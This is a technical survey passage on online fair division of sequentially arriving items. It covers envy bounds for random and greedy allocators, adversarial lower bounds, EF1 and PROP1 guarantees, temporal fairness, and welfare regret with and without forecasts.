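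With 10 agents and 10,000 items, each agent gets about 1,000 items and the standard deviation of the gap between two agents is about 45, or 4.5% of a bundle. With a million items, the standard deviation is about 450, or 0.45% of a bundle.

According to *Honor Among Bandits* (2024), any rule that is envy-free in expectation, even one that uses the values, has actual envy of at most $\sqrt T\log T$ with high probability.

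Nor does the allocator need to toss coins. Let $f_{ij}(t)$ be agent $i$'s envy of $j$ after $t$ items, where a negative number means that $i$ prefers their own bundle. Benadè and colleagues define a penalty

$$\phi(t)=\sum_{i\neq j} C^{\,T-t}\,e^{\,s\,(f_{ij}(t)-\lambda)},\qquad \lambda=10\sqrt{\frac{T\log n}{n}},$$

where $s$ is a small number that depends only on $T$ and $n$, and $C=1+(e^s+e^{-s}-2)/n$. The penalty is an upper limit on the probability that some agent's envy would end above $\lambda$ if the allocator handed out all the remaining items at random. It starts below 1. Giving the next item to a random agent would not raise it on average, so at least one recipient does not raise it, and the allocator picks whichever recipient makes it smallest. The penalty is therefore still below 1 after the last item. By then nothing is left to chance, so a probability below 1 must be zero,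 and nobody's envy exceeds $\lambda$.

This correction is greedy. The factor $C^{T-t}$ is the same for every possible recipient, so the allocator only compares how each choice would change the running totals, and it uses no information about the future except the number of items. The guarantee is loose, though. For 10 agents and 10,000 items, $\lambda$ is 480, nearly half of the 1,000 items in an average bundle.

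### Greedy rules that create envy

Benadè and colleagues show that envy can grow in proportion to $T$ under two more obvious greedy rules. One gives each item to the most envious agent, and the other chooses the recipient who leaves the maximum envy as small as possible.

To see how the latter rule goes wrong, suppose that two agents both value the first item at 0.3. Every later item is worth 0.9 to one agent and 0.4 to the other, and the agent who values it more alternates from item to item. In the table, an agent's gap is their envy of the other, which is again negative if they prefer their own bundle.

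| Item | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 | Recipient | Gap of agent 1 | Gap of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The allocator gives the second item to agent 2 because that leaves agent 1 with an envy of 0.6, whereas giving it to agent 1 would leave agent 2 with an envy of 0.7. The allocator makes the same comparison for every later item, and each time the item goes to the agent who values it less. After 101 items, each agent envies the other by about 25, and both would be better off swapping bundles. If the allocator had given each item to the agent who valued it more, neither would have envied the other.

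The rule depends only on the worst gap, so it will help the more envious agent a little even if the other loses a lot. The exponential penalty counts both gaps, and for these 101 items it gives every item after the first to the agent who values it at 0.9.

For two agents, there is an even simpler measure that works. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, note that a simple greedy rule keeps imbalance to order $\sqrt T$ in a closely related problem. Translated into envy, the rule is to minimize the sum of the squares of the two gaps, $g_1^2+g_2^2$. If the next item is worth $a$ to agent 1 and $b$ to agent 2, giving it to one or the other changes this sum by

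$$a^2+b^2\ \pm\ 2\,(b\,g_2-a\,g_1).$$

One of the two signs makes the last term zero or negative, so the better choice adds at most $a^2+b^2\le 2$ to the sum. After $T$ items the sum is at most $2T$, so neither agent's envy exceeds $\sqrt{2T}$. On the sequence above, this rule makes the same bad choices for the first five items but gives the sixth to the agent who values it more.

Greedily maximizing Nash welfare instead bounds envy as a ratio. Yang and colleagues prove that, if every value is either zero or between $\varepsilon$ and 1, an agent values another's bundle at no more than about $1+2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times their own in the long run, and that no smaller factor is possible for this rule. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the factor is 5.6. The factor does not increase as items accumulate, but the difference in value between the two bundles can grow in proportion to $T$.

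When agents either want an item or don't, greedy correction does much better. Balanced Like, which Aleksandrov and Walsh describe in their survey, considers only the agents who want the item and picks at random among those with the fewest items so far. Its allocations are EF1 in this setting, but agents may gain by pretending not to want an item to get priority for a less popular one later.

### What an adversary can force

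No rule can do much better than random allocation against an adversary who reacts to earlier allocations. Benadè and colleagues prove that such an adversary can force envy of order $(T/n)^{r/2}$ for every $r$ below 1, a bound that approaches $\sqrt{T/n}$ as $r$ approaches 1.

The proof for two agents, L and R, shows why it is hard to correct an imbalance. While both have the same number of items, the next one is worth 1 to each. When L is $d$ items ahead, the next is worth 1 to L but only $v_d$ to R, and $v_d$ falls as $d$ grows. The roles are reversed when R is ahead. If $v_1$ is 0.41 and L gets the first item and R the second, they have one item each, but R values L's item at 1 and its own at 0.41. Alternating like this adds 0.59 to R's envy with every pair of items.

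When L gets further ahead, later exchanges add less to R's envy, because the values $v_d$ fall more and more slowly. But the lead itself also makes R envious. With $v_d=(d+1)^r-d^r$, a lead of $K$ items creates envy of $K^r$, and the later exchanges add roughly $T K^{r-2}$ in total. The allocator's best compromise is a lead of about $\sqrt T$ items, which leaves R with envy of order $T^{r/2}$.

Donors to a food bank don't choose each donation to create envy based on who received the earlier ones. In a more realistic worst case, the values are fixed in advance, so they can't depend on the allocator's coin tosses. The best bounds for this case come from discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly one can divide lists of numbers. Each list must go on one of several piles as it arrives, and the aim is to keep the piles' totals nearly equal in every position. If each list holds the agents' values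 for one item, and each pile is one agent's bundle, then equal totals in position $i$ mean that agent $i$ values all the bundles equally. A good balancing rule therefore also limits envy. Balance is a stronger condition than necessary, because there is also no envy when each agent values their own bundle more than the others.

Halpern and colleagues use this link to determine how fast envy must grow for a fixed list of items. The table below shows their results, with the number of agents held constant in the two middle rows.

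| What the allocator faces | Achievable envy after $T$ items | Known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Values chosen in reaction to its decisions | order $\sqrt{T\log n/n}$ | order $(T/n)^{r/2}$ for every $r<1$ |
| Worst-case values fixed in advance | order $\sqrt{\log T}$ | order $(\log T)^{r/2}$ for every $r<1$ |
| Independent draws from one distribution | a constant | none given |
| All items available at once | 1 | 1 |

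For a million items, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt{\log T}$ is less than 4. Most of the envy in the top row therefore comes from an adversary who reacts, and much less comes from not knowing the future. The bounds in the second row concern rare bad outcomes. The allocator stays within the upper bound with high probability, and the adversary is guaranteed only a probability of at least $1/T$ of exceeding the lower bound.

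For most of the sequence, the method for independent draws gives each item to whoever values it most, which for some distributions builds up envy of order $\sqrt T$. It then uses roughly the last $\sqrt T\log T$ items to reduce that envy, by favouring the agents whom others envy least. Up to a constant factor, that is about 14,000 items out of a million. The method works only if the allocator knows when the sequence will end. It also requires agents' tastes to be unrelated to one another, which excludes cases such as a pallet that every charity wants more than usual.

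### Envy against efficiency

A rule can keep envy low and still waste a lot, since the random rule may send the frozen fish to a charity without a freezer. In a small example from Aleksandrov and Walsh, agent 1 values the first item at 1 and the second at 2, while agent 2 values them at 2 and 1. The sequence might stop after one item, so a rule that is envy-free in expectation must give each agent an even chance of getting it. It must then do the same for the second item. Each agent's expected value is 1.5, although both would get 2 if each received their favourite.

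The loss grows with the number of agents. In a proof in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (2019), the items come in $n$ equal blocks, and those in block $i$ are worth 1 to agent $i$ and a tiny $\varepsilon$ to everyone else. Giving each agent their own block would yield $T/n$ apiece. But the adversary may make everything worthless after any block, and an agent who had received far less than an equal share of the items by then would be left with envy proportional to the shortfall. Any rule whose expected envy always grows more slowly than $T$ must therefore spread each block almost evenly. Each agent then gets an expected utility of at most about

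$$\frac Tn\left(\frac1n+\varepsilon\right),$$

which is barely more than $1/n$ of what they could have had. With 10 agents and 1,000 items, that means about 10 instead of 100.

*Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* (2023) concludes that no rule can offer a worthwhile guarantee of both fairness and efficiency against a worst-case adversary. Both are possible if values come from probability distributions, even when the agents' tastes are correlated. The conflict is therefore sharp only when the allocator cannot rule out that the later blocks are worthless. An allocator with even a rough idea of what is coming could give agent 1 most of the first block.

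### Taking items back

A university that buys microscopes can move them between departments later. In *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past*, He, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) study how many such moves an allocator must make to keep the allocation envy-free up to one item (EF1) after every arrival. With two agents and $T$ items, an allocator who doesn't know which items will arrive may need at least $\lfloor T/6\rfloor$ moves, and $T$ moves are always enough.

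The adversary forces the moves by sending items in pairs. The first item of each pair is worth 1 to both agents. Whoever gets it also values the second at 1, but the other agent values the second at only 1/4. To maintain EF1, the allocator must give each agent one of the two, so whoever gets the second falls behind by 3/4 by their own valuation. After three pairs, one agent has received the second item at least twice. Even counting earlier items, that agent's envy is at least 1.25, which is more than any single item is worth, so EF1 fails unless the allocator has moved something. The adversary then multiplies all the values by 14, so that earlier items have little effect, and starts again.

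By the sixtieth item, the stakes are about 20 billion times what they were at the start, which is unrealistic for a microscope budget. Amanatidis, Lolos and colleagues (2025), in *Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances*, rule out such growth by allowing each agent only two possible values for an item, one high and one low. This makes the problem easier, but a deterministic rule that can't move items after allocating them still can't guarantee more than half of EF1 at every step, even for two agents. Half of EF1 means that each agent values their own bundle at least half as much as the other's bundle after one item is removed from it.

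With three or more agents and no knowledge of the future, He and his co-authors give a method that needs at most $2T^{3/2}$ moves for $T$ items, which is two million moves for 10,000 items, or 200 per item. The method divides a main pile by round-robin in one order and a side pile of recent arrivals in the reverse order, so that no agent is at a disadvantage in both. They conjecture that a number of moves proportional to $T$ is enough.

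### A little foresight

Waiting until the end of the day and dividing that day's items together is an easy way to learn part of the future. For items that arrive in batches of $m$, Benadè and colleagues guarantee envy of order at most $\sqrt{T\log n/m}$. This is their bound for single items with $m$ in place of $n$, so the guarantee improves only when a batch has more items than there are agents. By this measure, a food bank with 50 charities gains little from collecting 20 pallets before it sends any out.

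All these bounds on envy also have a blind spot. If a charity has a use for only 20 of 10,000 items, a promise that its envy will stay below 45 is worthless. Proportionality up to one item, or PROP1, avoids this by judging each agent's bundle against their own total. Let $G$ be the set of all the items. PROP1 requires

$$v_i(A_i)+\max_{g\notin A_i}v_i(g)\ \ge\ \frac{v_i(G)}{n},$$

so that adding one item from outside would bring the agent up to an equal share. It is weaker than EF1.

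Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, prove that without information about the future, no rule can guarantee any positive fraction of PROP1 against an adversary who reacts to its choices. This remains true if the guarantee allows two extra items, or any other fixed number, and if the rule knows how many items will come. The adversary reduces two agents' margins in turn until both are close to the limit, then sends a last item that both want.

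The allocator can do better if it knows the highest value that each agent will put on any item. It can then guarantee 19/30 of PROP1 for any number of agents. The best earlier guarantee from the same information was $1/n$ for $n$ agents, or 1/30 for 30 agents. If at most $\kappa$ agents want any given item, the guaranteed fraction is the larger of 19/30 and $n/(n+\kappa)$, which is 5/6 for 10 agents and $\kappa=2$. If the highest values are only forecasts, and the true ones may be up to 20% lower, 10 agents are still guaranteed 51% of PROP1.

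Neoh and Teh also show that when the adversary fixes the values in advance, the fully random rule achieves a fraction of PROP1 of order $1/\log(n/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Choosing at random only among the agents who want the item improves this fraction by a factor of up to order $n/\kappa$, but it can increase envy, because each agent enters fewer lotteries and each one matters more.

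Seeing upcoming items also helps. In the two-value model, Amanatidis and colleagues show that an allocator who always sees the next $n-1$ items can ensure that removing two items would always eliminate any agent's envy of another, and can achieve EF1 after every $n$-th item. With two agents, for example, seeing one item ahead is enough for EF1 after every second item.

### Knowing the whole schedule

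With two agents, an allocator who knows all the future items can keep the allocation EF1 at every step without ever reallocating an item. The construction by He and colleagues starts from a moment when neither agent envies the other, and gives each new item to an agent whom the other doesn't envy. If the two come to envy each other, swapping everything they have received since that moment removes the envy, and the procedure starts again. Because the allocator knows the sequence, it can work out these swaps before the first item arrives and give each item directly to its final owner, instead of exchanging items already handed out.

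In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Elkind, Lam and colleagues call the resulting property temporal EF1: the running totals must satisfy EF1 after every round. They extend the two-agent method to chores, and prove that temporal EF1 is also always possible for goods in three other cases:

- There are only two types of item, such as food and clothing. The allocator deals out one type in a fixed order of agents and the other in the reverse order.
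- Each item has a single price, and each agent values it either at that price or at nothing.
- Each agent's values rise to a peak and then fall, as the need for supplies might around a storm.

Outside such cases, an allocator may be unable to maintain EF1 even when it knows the whole sequence in advance. He et al. found a sequence of 23 items for three agents in which every way of handing out the items violates EF1 at some point. Even with full knowledge of the sequence, the allocator may have to reassign a number of items proportional to $T$. For three or more agents, Elkind et al. show that deciding whether a given sequence allows temporal EF1 is NP-hard.

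Even where temporal EF1 is possible, requiring it may make the final division less fair. Suppose two agents both value three items at 1, 1 and 2, in order of arrival. If one agent got the first two items, the other would have nothing and would still be envious after one item was removed. EF1 after the second round therefore forces the allocator to give each agent one item. The third item then goes to one of them, and the final totals are 3 and 1. Giving the first two items to one agent and the third to the other would have led to totals of 2 and 2, with no envy.

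Requiring temporal EF1 can leave both agents worse off. Suppose the first two items are each worth 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and the next three are each worth 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. Giving each agent the items they prefer yields totals of 4 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2, and neither envies the other. But temporal EF1 again requires splitting the first two items. If agent 2 then got all three remaining items, agent 1 would have a total of 2 and value agent 2's bundle at 5, or 3 without its best item, which violates EF1. Agent 1 must therefore get at least one of the last three, so agents 1 and 2 end with totals of 3 and 5, or 4 and 3, respectively.

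This is an instance of a general conflict between temporal EF1 and Pareto optimality. A division is Pareto optimal if no other division would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* shows that the two properties can be incompatible even for two agents, and that it is NP-hard to tell whether they are.

An allocator who insists on temporal EF1 therefore gives up some of the benefit of planning, despite knowing everything it needs to plan. It may have good reason to do so. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah observe that the allocator may be sure the final allocation will be fair, while the agents have to take this on trust. In the example with values of 1, 1 and 2, one agent must go two rounds with nothing, which is unfair to that agent if the third item never arrives.

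Cookson and his co-authors also study days on which several items arrive together, and show that each day's division can largely be fair by itself while the divisions also add up to something fair. For any number of agents, some allocation is always EF1 on every day and PROP1 overall. For two agents, EF1 on every day is compatible with EF1 for the running totals, so the allocator could have kept the running totals of Alice and Bob's desserts EF1 by choosing differently among the divisions that were fair for the day. The daily guarantee is stronger than EF1 because it holds for any values that agree with each agent's ranking of the items.

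When the same items arrive every day, using round-robin in one order on the first day and in the reverse order on the second keeps the running totals EF1 for any number of agents. It is still unknown whether some schedule always does this for three or more days.

### Adding up envy over time

Temporal EF1 forbids some imbalances even if they are brief. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, by Goldberg, Robinson and Teh, proposes a softer objective: the largest envy between any two agents after each item, summed over all items. An imbalance is then acceptable if it is either brief or small.

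For the three items worth 1, 1 and 2, the largest envy after each item is 1, 0 and 2 if the allocator follows temporal EF1, and 1, 2 and 0 if it aims for an equal final split. Both add up to 3, so the two approaches have the same objective value.

The paper's own example is less evenly matched. Two agents with the same tastes receive 100 small items worth 0.99 each, followed by one worth 100. To minimize the final envy, the allocator gives all the small items to one agent and the large one to the other. The final envy is only 1, but the cumulative envy is about 5,000, because the second agent has nothing for 100 rounds. Alternating the small items lowers the cumulative envy to 149.5 but raises the final envy to 100.

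Which plan is better depends on what happens after the last item arrives, but the objective only counts envy up to that point. If the agents keep their bundles for another 49 rounds, the two plans have the same cumulative envy, and after that the plan with the equal finish has less. The objective makes sense for pallets of food that charities use up within days. But for affordable housing, one of the applications Goldberg and his co-authors have in mind, people live with the final allocation for decades.

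Finding the plan with the least cumulative envy is hard even though the allocator knows everything. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the minimum, even if all agents have the same values. The difficulty comes partly from the number of agents, since an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum when that number is fixed and the agents have identical whole-number values.

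The problem is also easier when the allocator can choose the order of the items, as a food bank can when it has several pallets in storage. If all $n$ agents value the items identically, a simple greedy method keeps cumulative envy within a factor of $n/(n-1)$ of the minimum for $n\ge3$, and within 3/2 for two agents. With 10 charities, cumulative envy is at most about 11% above the minimum.

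## Fair totals when utilities are unpredictable

An allocation can be free of envy and still leave everyone badly off. Measuring how close an allocator comes to the fairest possible totals requires a welfare function and a benchmark chosen with hindsight. How close a policy can get depends heavily on the benchmark. If utilities are not too erratic, some policies get arbitrarily close to the best fixed allocation. But when there are many agents, no policy can guarantee more than a small fraction of what full hindsight would achieve.

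Si Salem and colleagues define fairness regret using the fixed benchmark. It is the most that a policy's alpha-fair score can fall short of the best single allocation's score when the allocator must choose before seeing each round's utilities.

When $\alpha=0$, the score is total utility, and standard learning methods drive the regret to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. They work because a unit of utility given today counts the same whatever happens later. When $\alpha>0$, that unit counts for more if the recipient ends up with low total utility, and the allocator doesn't yet know whether that will happen.

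### Two futures with the same beginning

Si Salem and his co-authors prove that this difficulty sometimes cannot be overcome. In a simple case from their proof, the allocator picks a number $x$ between −1 and 1 in each round of the first half of the period. Agent 1 gets $1+x$ and agent 2 gets $2-x$. In the second half, $x$ has no effect. Either both agents get 1 per round, or agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets nothing.

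| Average $x$ in the first half | Final averages if both then get 1 | Final averages if agent 1 then gets everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.25, 1.25) | (1.75, 0.75) |
| 0 | (1, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) |
| −0.5 | (0.75, 1.75) | (1.25, 1.25) |

With hindsight, a fixed choice would give both agents 1.25 in either future, but that choice is 0.5 in one future and −0.5 in the other. The allocator can't tell which future it faces until halfway through, which is too late. The best compromise is 0, which always leaves one agent with 1 and the other with 1.5. The loss, measured by the sum of logarithms, is about 0.04 however many rounds there are.

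The averages add up to 2.5 in every cell, so an allocator interested only in total utility would have no regret. For any $\alpha>0$ and at least two agents, no policy's regret vanishes against an unrestricted adversary. A longer period gives the allocator more rounds to learn from, but it also lengthens the stretch that the allocator can't predict.

### Disturbances that still allow learning

Regret can vanish if the adversary's disturbances are limited. Si Salem and colleagues measure these disturbances in two ways, and it is enough for either measure to grow more slowly than $T$.

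One measure adds up how far each agent's utility under the best fixed allocation is from its average over the period. Limiting this sum allows for internet traffic that is predictable apart from occasional spikes caused by breaking news, but rules out the example above. If both agents get 1 in the second half, the best fixed choice gives each of them 1.5 per round in the first half and 1 in the second, so each is 0.25 away from the average in every round, and the sum grows in proportion to $T$.

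The other measure divides the period into consecutive blocks, so that highs and lows within a block cancel out. It adds a penalty for long blocks, so their length must grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Traffic that varies widely from hour to hour but looks much the same every day is therefore acceptable if the period spans enough days.

### A policy that adjusts the agents' weights

Their policy rests on the fact that a fair allocator acts like one that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with the right weights. For proportional fairness, this follows from

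$$\log U=\min_{w>0}\,\big(wU-\log w-1\big),$$

where the minimum is at $w=1/U$. For general $\alpha$, the right weight for agent $i$ is $1/\bar U_i^{\alpha}$, where $\bar U_i$ is the agent's final average. Poorer agents therefore have larger weights, and the difference grows with $\alpha$.

Since the policy can't know the final averages, it learns the weights and the allocation together:

1. It starts with any permitted allocation and any weights within a range that the allocator must supply. The range depends on how low and how high the averages could be under the best fixed allocation.
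2. It applies the current allocation and then observes everyone's utilities.
3. It shifts the allocation slightly in the direction that would have raised the weighted sum fastest in the round just finished. If this leads outside the permitted set, it moves to the nearest permitted allocation.
4. It updates each weight by $w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta_t\big(w_i^{-1/\alpha}-u_{t,i}\big)$, where $u_{t,i}$ is the utility that agent $i$ just received and the step size $\eta_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

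In the last step, $w_i^{-1/\alpha}$ is the average utility that matches the agent's current weight. For example, when $\alpha=1$, a weight of 0.5 matches an average of 2, so the weight rises if the agent gets a utility of 1 this round and falls if it gets 3. Agents with low averages therefore have more weight in later rounds.

Like greedy correction, the policy makes no forecast, but it is more cautious. Each round's utilities become known too late to choose the fairest option for that round, so the policy makes a small adjustment for the next one.

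Its regret is at most of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac{D_T}{T},$$

where $D_T$ is the smaller of the two measures of disturbance. No policy can improve on the order $1/\sqrt T$, so halving that part of the regret takes four times as many rounds.

However, the constant can be very large. The leading term is proportional to $1/u_{\min}^{\alpha}$, where $u_{\min}$ is the lowest average that any agent might have under the best fixed allocation. With $u_{\min}=0.1$, the default in the paper's simulations, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 makes this term 100 times as large, and offsetting the increase would take 10,000 times as many rounds. The theorem is therefore least useful when $\alpha$ is high, which is when the allocator gives the most weight to the worst-off agents.

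Si Salem and colleagues simulate a network of caches, which store copies of files close to users. Each agent owns some of the caches, and its utility is the retrieval cost that the stored files save. The simulations compare the horizon policy with one that pursues fairness in each round using the same kind of gradient steps. When each batch contains a single request, the horizon policy approaches the average utilities of the best fixed allocation, while the per-round policy ends up with an allocation where some agent could do better without any other doing worse. With 50 requests per batch, the two policies behave much the same, because each round then looks like the average.

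In another test, two agents face the same requests overall, but the popular files keep changing for one agent and not for the other. The horizon policy treats them equally, while the per-round policy gives the first agent about 20% more and wastes capacity. With up to four agents and $\alpha$ up to 3, fairness over the horizon reduces total utility by less than 4%. The request patterns all meet the limits on disturbance, so these results don't show how the horizon policy performs when requests exceed those limits.

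*Fair Resource Allocation in Virtualized O-RAN Platforms* (Aslan et al., 2024) extends this kind of regret to mobile networks that must satisfy two sides. It adds a second fairness function for cost savings, which may use a different $\alpha$ from the one for utilities.

*Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) models refugee families arriving in batches and requires fairness within each batch rather than in final totals. Similar families in the same batch must have similar expected outcomes. The allocator maximizes total welfare, summed over rounds, subject to this rule and to limited capacity. If arrivals are drawn independently from one distribution, the total loss relative to the best fair plan over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. But the fairness rule doesn't apply across batches, so a family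 may do worse than an identical one that arrived a month earlier.

### Max-min fairness against full hindsight

Suppose each item is worth 1 to one of ten agents, picked at random, and nothing to the others. If the allocator must act before learning who wants the item, the best it can do is split every item evenly. In the long run no fixed allocation is fairer, so the regret vanishes. But an allocator with hindsight would give each item to the agent who wants it, and every agent would get ten times as much.

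Kawase and Sumita (2021) use this example in *Online Max-min Fair Allocation* to explain why they let the allocator see an item's values before assigning it. In *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation*, Harada, Ito and Sumita (2025) study an intermediate case, in which the allocator learns what an item is worth to an agent only by assigning it to that agent.

Kawase and Sumita measure the competitive ratio for egalitarian welfare, with indivisible items worth at most 1 each. Any rule can do badly at the start of the sequence, because if everybody wants the first item, the adversary can make all later items worthless to someone who didn't get it. With only $n$ items for $n$ agents, even a randomized rule can't guarantee more than $1/n!$ of the best possible minimum utility on average, which is 1/120 for five agents. They therefore concentrate on long sequences in which the best possible minimum is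 large.

The best ratio is then $1/n$. To see why no rule can do better, suppose everyone wants each of the first 1,000 items, and everyone except one randomly chosen agent wants each of the next $1,000(n-1)$. With hindsight, the allocator gives that agent the first 1,000 items, and everyone ends with 1,000. Without hindsight, that agent can expect only $1,000/n$. Giving each item to a randomly chosen agent also achieves a ratio of $1/n$, so looking at the values does not improve the best ratio against a worst-case adversary.

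Greedy rules do worse. Kawase and Sumita consider rules that apply a fixed increasing function to each agent's total and give each item to the agent whose result it would raise most. Greedy Nash welfare is one such rule. For two agents, none of these rules guarantees more than 38.2% of the best possible minimum total, although other rules can guarantee 50%. Their proof again uses two futures. Suppose 10,000 items arrive, each worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.01 to agent 2.

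- If the rule gives agent 2 fewer than 3,820 of them, the last 100 items are worth 1 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. Both agents could have had 100, but agent 2 has less than 38.2.
- If the rule gives agent 2 more than that, agent 1 has at most 6,180. The next 6,180 items are worth 1 to both agents, and greedy correction gives nearly all of them to agent 2, who is far behind. Another 16,180 items then arrive that only agent 2 wants. Both could have had 16,180, but agent 1 still has only about 6,180.

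Alternating within each type of item gives each agent half of every type, so it achieves at least half of the best possible minimum utility in both futures. For more than two agents, Kawase and Sumita need a more elaborate rule, in which agents pass up items that others value more. It guarantees each agent nearly $1/n$ of the total value of the items, by the agent's own valuation, minus a constant. With five agents and a share 10% below $1/n$, the constant is 1.44 billion, so the guarantee is above zero only if an agent values all the items together at more than about 8 billion. The amount subtracted is much smaller when items are allocated at random.

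These poor ratios depend on the order of arrival. A greedy rule that discounts items for agents who already have a lot is nearly optimal when the items are independent draws from one distribution. *Online Algorithms for the Santa Claus Problem* (2022) presents an algorithm that brings the smallest agent total arbitrarily close to the best possible when an adversary chooses the items but they arrive in random order, provided each item adds little to any agent's total.

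### One forecast per agent

Nash welfare is also hard to guarantee without information about the future. Yang and colleagues prove that no online rule can guarantee more than $1/(n!)^{1/n}$ of the best Nash welfare, even if every item is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent. For ten agents, that is 22%. To see why, suppose the items arrive in blocks, each much longer than all the earlier ones combined. After each block, the agent who received the least from it loses interest in all later items, so in hindsight that agent should have received the whole block.

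Their greedy rule, PACE, comes within a constant factor of this limit if no positive value is very small. Without forecasts, greedy correction is therefore roughly as good as any other method for this objective, but it improves little when forecasts are available.

*Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2020) studies divisible goods when the allocator has a forecast of how much each agent would value all the items together. Even if these forecasts are equal and exact, greedy correction can achieve only a fraction of order $1/n$ of the best Nash welfare, no better than splitting everything evenly.

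Greedy correction goes wrong by giving too much to agents who have little so far. Suppose A has a total utility of 0.005 and B has 1, and today's item is worth 0.01 to A and 1 to B. Greedy correction gives A three quarters of the item, because that split maximizes the product of their totals today. A gains 0.0075, while B gets 0.75 less than it would from the whole item. This is a poor trade if plenty of later items will be valuable to A.

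Banerjee and colleagues' Set-Aside Greedy algorithm avoids this by dividing each item in half. It splits one half equally among all $n$ agents, which guarantees each agent at least $1/(2n)$ of their total value. It allocates the other half greedily, but counts this guaranteed share as if the agents had already received it. If A and B each value all the items at 4 in total, each one's guaranteed share is 1. The algorithm then no longer treats A as urgently in need, and it gives the whole greedy half of today's item to B.

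*The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a short analysis of the same rule when all agents have the same known total. Its bound implies that the rule achieves at least $1/(2\ln(n+1))$ of the best Nash welfare. With 50 agents, this guarantee is 13%, compared with 2% for an even split. Banerjee and colleagues show that no rule using these forecasts can do much better as the number of agents grows.

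A bad forecast costs more if it is too high than if it is too low. Suppose agent $i$'s forecast may be too high by a factor of $c_i$ or too low by a factor of $d_i$. Then the best Nash welfare exceeds what the algorithm achieves by at most a constant times

$$\Big(\prod_i c_i\Big)^{1/n}\Big(\log 2n+\frac1n\sum_i\log d_i\Big).$$

For 50 agents with perfect forecasts, this expression is 4.6. It rises to 6.9 if every forecast is ten times too low, and to 46 if every forecast is ten times too high. Underestimates make the algorithm behave more like plain greedy correction, while overestimates make it pass over agents because they are forecast to gain a lot later. Overestimating just one agent tenfold raises the expression by less than 5%, but that agent may get little beyond the guaranteed 1% of their total value.

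### Why knowing the totals is not enough

Perfect forecasts of the totals help less with egalitarian welfare, for which Banerjee and colleagues show that the guaranteed fraction is still at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. Their example has nine agents in three groups of three, and each agent's values add up to 1. The members of each group first want the same item, worth 1/2 to each of them. Two of them later each see another item worth 1/2 that nobody else wants. The third has to wait for the last item, which the third members of the other two groups also want.

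The allocator can't tell at first which member will be left over, so the best it can do is split each contested item equally. The leftover agents end with 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. With hindsight, the allocator would have given them the first item in each group, and everyone would have had at least 1/2. With 100 agents in groups of ten, the leftover agents get 0.1 when they could have had 0.5. The forecast is correct for every agent, but it doesn't include how much competition each will face.

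Generalized means connect the two objectives. The $p$-mean of the totals is

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i U_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

which ranks certain outcomes as alpha-fairness does with $\alpha=1-p$. Barman, Khan and Maiti (2021), in *Universal and Tight Online Algorithms for Generalized-Mean Welfare*, gave the first guarantees for the whole family, including a fraction of order $1/(\sqrt n\log n)$ for egalitarian welfare. Huang and colleagues closed most of the remaining gaps. The table shows roughly what is possible when the allocator knows every agent's total value and these totals are equal, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

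| Objective | $\alpha$ | Best guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility ($p=1$) | 0 | 1 |
| $p=1/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nash welfare ($p=0$) | 1 | $1/\log n$ |
| $p=-1/2$ | 3/2 | $1/n^{1/3}$ |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 2 | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Egalitarian welfare ($p=-\infty$) | infinity | $1/\sqrt n$ |

The guarantee falls quickly between Nash welfare and the harmonic mean ($\alpha=2$), then stays about the same. An allocator already using the harmonic mean therefore loses little more in the worst case by switching to max-min fairness.

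In every row from $p=-1$ up to Nash welfare, the allocator can rely mainly on greedy Nash welfare, as long as it also distributes part of each item evenly. For more egalitarian objectives, Huang and colleagues add a component that helps the few agents whose prospects are still poor, judged by what they have and what the remaining items are worth to them.

A more informative number for each agent can overcome the $\sqrt n$ barrier. Cohen and Panigrahi's *A General Framework for Learning-Augmented Online Allocation* obtains nearly optimal allocations of divisible goods from one learned parameter per agent, for both egalitarian and Nash welfare. This parameter must contain more information than the agent's total value, because all the totals in the nine-agent example are the same. It must still be learned from data, presumably from earlier periods that resemble the present one.

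An allocator can do even better if it knows the distribution of the items. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in Dynamic Fair Allocation* (Balseiro and Xia, 2023) shows that a fixed plan then loses only a constant amount compared with the best allocation in hindsight, however long the period, for every generalized mean except egalitarian welfare. For egalitarian welfare, the loss can be of order $\sqrt T$, but revising the plan a few times keeps it constant.

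### What a low ratio says about fairness

Nash welfare, measured here as the geometric mean of utilities, illustrates why Si Salem and colleagues distrust competitive ratios well below one. Suppose 100 agents could each have had a utility of 1. The geometric mean is about half of the best possible if 99 of them get 1 and the last gets $10^{-30}$, and it is also half if all of them get 0.5. An allocator who compared the two policies by this ratio alone could not tell which one left a person with almost nothing.

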